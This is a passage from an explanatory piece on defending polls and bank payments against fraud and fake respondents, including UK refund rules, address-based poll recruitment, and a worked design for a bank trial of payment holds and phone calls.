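Excluding people who cannot get a credential can also distort a poll. Suppose they make up 3 per cent of the population and 70 per cent of them support a candidate, against 50 per cent of everyone else. The candidate's true support is 50.6 per cent, but a poll limited to credential holders would show 50. That error of 0.6 points compares with the 1 point by which the 31 fakes would have shifted a tied poll. A forum or polling firm should therefore offer another way to take part, such as a phone interview, and use credentials first where one person with many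 accounts could do the most damage.

### Delaying and refunding payments

Banks can act against fraud whether or not the fraudster used AI. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer to a criminal, up to £85,000 per case. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use. A bank can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves.

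British banks can also hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A romance scammer may have spent weeks winning a victim's trust, and a day's delay gives someone else a chance to raise doubts. American protection is weaker because federal rules on electronic payments mainly cover transfers the customer did not authorise, and these victims make the transfers themselves.

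The British refund duty doesn't cover cash, gold, international payments or money that victims first move to their own cryptocurrency account, a common step in fake investments. It is also difficult to tell whether the duty reduces fraud, because losses were already falling before it began. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, losses to this type of fraud fell from £583 million in 2021 to £460 million in 2023. Refunds could also make some customers less careful, which is the usual argument for the deduction and the negligence rule.

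### Recruiting and reporting on poll respondents

A polling firm can avoid most fake respondents by choosing addresses at random and inviting the people who live there, because nobody can volunteer. This is slow and expensive, and many people don't reply, but it guards against people who give joke answers as well as machines. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), from the Pew Research Center, describes a survey that anyone could join, in which 12 per cent of adults under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. In another such survey, a fifth of young adults agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 per cent when Pew put the same question to people it had recruited by address.

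Disclosure costs much less. The American Association for Public Opinion Research already runs a scheme whose members publish how they recruited respondents, what they asked and how they weighted the answers. Members could also publish how many respondents they rejected as fake and how often their checks reject real people, without revealing how the checks work. They should also state whether a model generated any of the answers. Disclosure won't stop a determined attacker, but it gives newspapers grounds for ignoring a poll from a firm that refuses to publish this information.

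### A regional bank tests two measures

Suppose a bank's customers make 2 million payments a year to people they have never paid before. The bank's software flags 20,000 of these as suspicious, and 600 of those, or 3 per cent, are scams with an average loss of $8,000. The bank decides to refund victims and, where the law allows, to hold flagged payments for 24 hours while an employee phones the customer.

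A bank that plans to introduce both refunds and phone calls should make refunds available to everybody before it starts the calls. Victims have more reason to report a scam if they might get their money back, so reports could rise even if the number of scams stayed the same. If the bank started both measures on the same day and compared the results with the previous year, it might conclude that its phone calls had caused more fraud.

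Once the number of reports has settled, the bank randomly divides its customers into two groups. It holds flagged payments and phones the customer in one group, and keeps its current on-screen warning in the other. With the usual significance level and power, detecting a fall from 3 to 2 per cent requires

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.03 \times 0.97 + 0.02 \times 0.98)}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

flagged payments in each group, which the bank would have after about five months if few customers were flagged twice. Over a full year, with 10,000 flagged payments in the first group, a fall of this size would prevent 100 scams and save $800,000. If each call took a quarter of an hour, the calls would take 2,500 hours in total. The bank would also hold up 9,700 honest payments, or 97 for every scam it prevented.

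When a bank holds a payment, the scammer may tell the victim to use another bank or withdraw cash. The bank should therefore count everything customers in each group lose over the next 90 days, and ask a sample of them about losses elsewhere. It should also check whose legitimate payments it delays. If most are from people over 80, the software may be treating age itself as a warning sign. Staff should test the wording of the call on real customers of different ages, because simulated customers may be too similar to one another.

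Refunds need a different check because every customer is eligible. The bank can record how much of the stolen money it returns, how quickly it pays, and whether it refuses claims more often from older people or those with a different first language. It can also compare how many customers continue past an on-screen warning before and after the refund policy changes, to see whether refunds make them careless.

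The bank should be careful about abandoning the calls if the trial finds no significant difference. At $40 an hour, the calls would cost $100,000 a year and pay for themselves by preventing 13 scams, a fall in the scam rate of about 0.13 percentage points. Even with a year's data, the trial would reliably detect only a fall of about 0.7 points or more.
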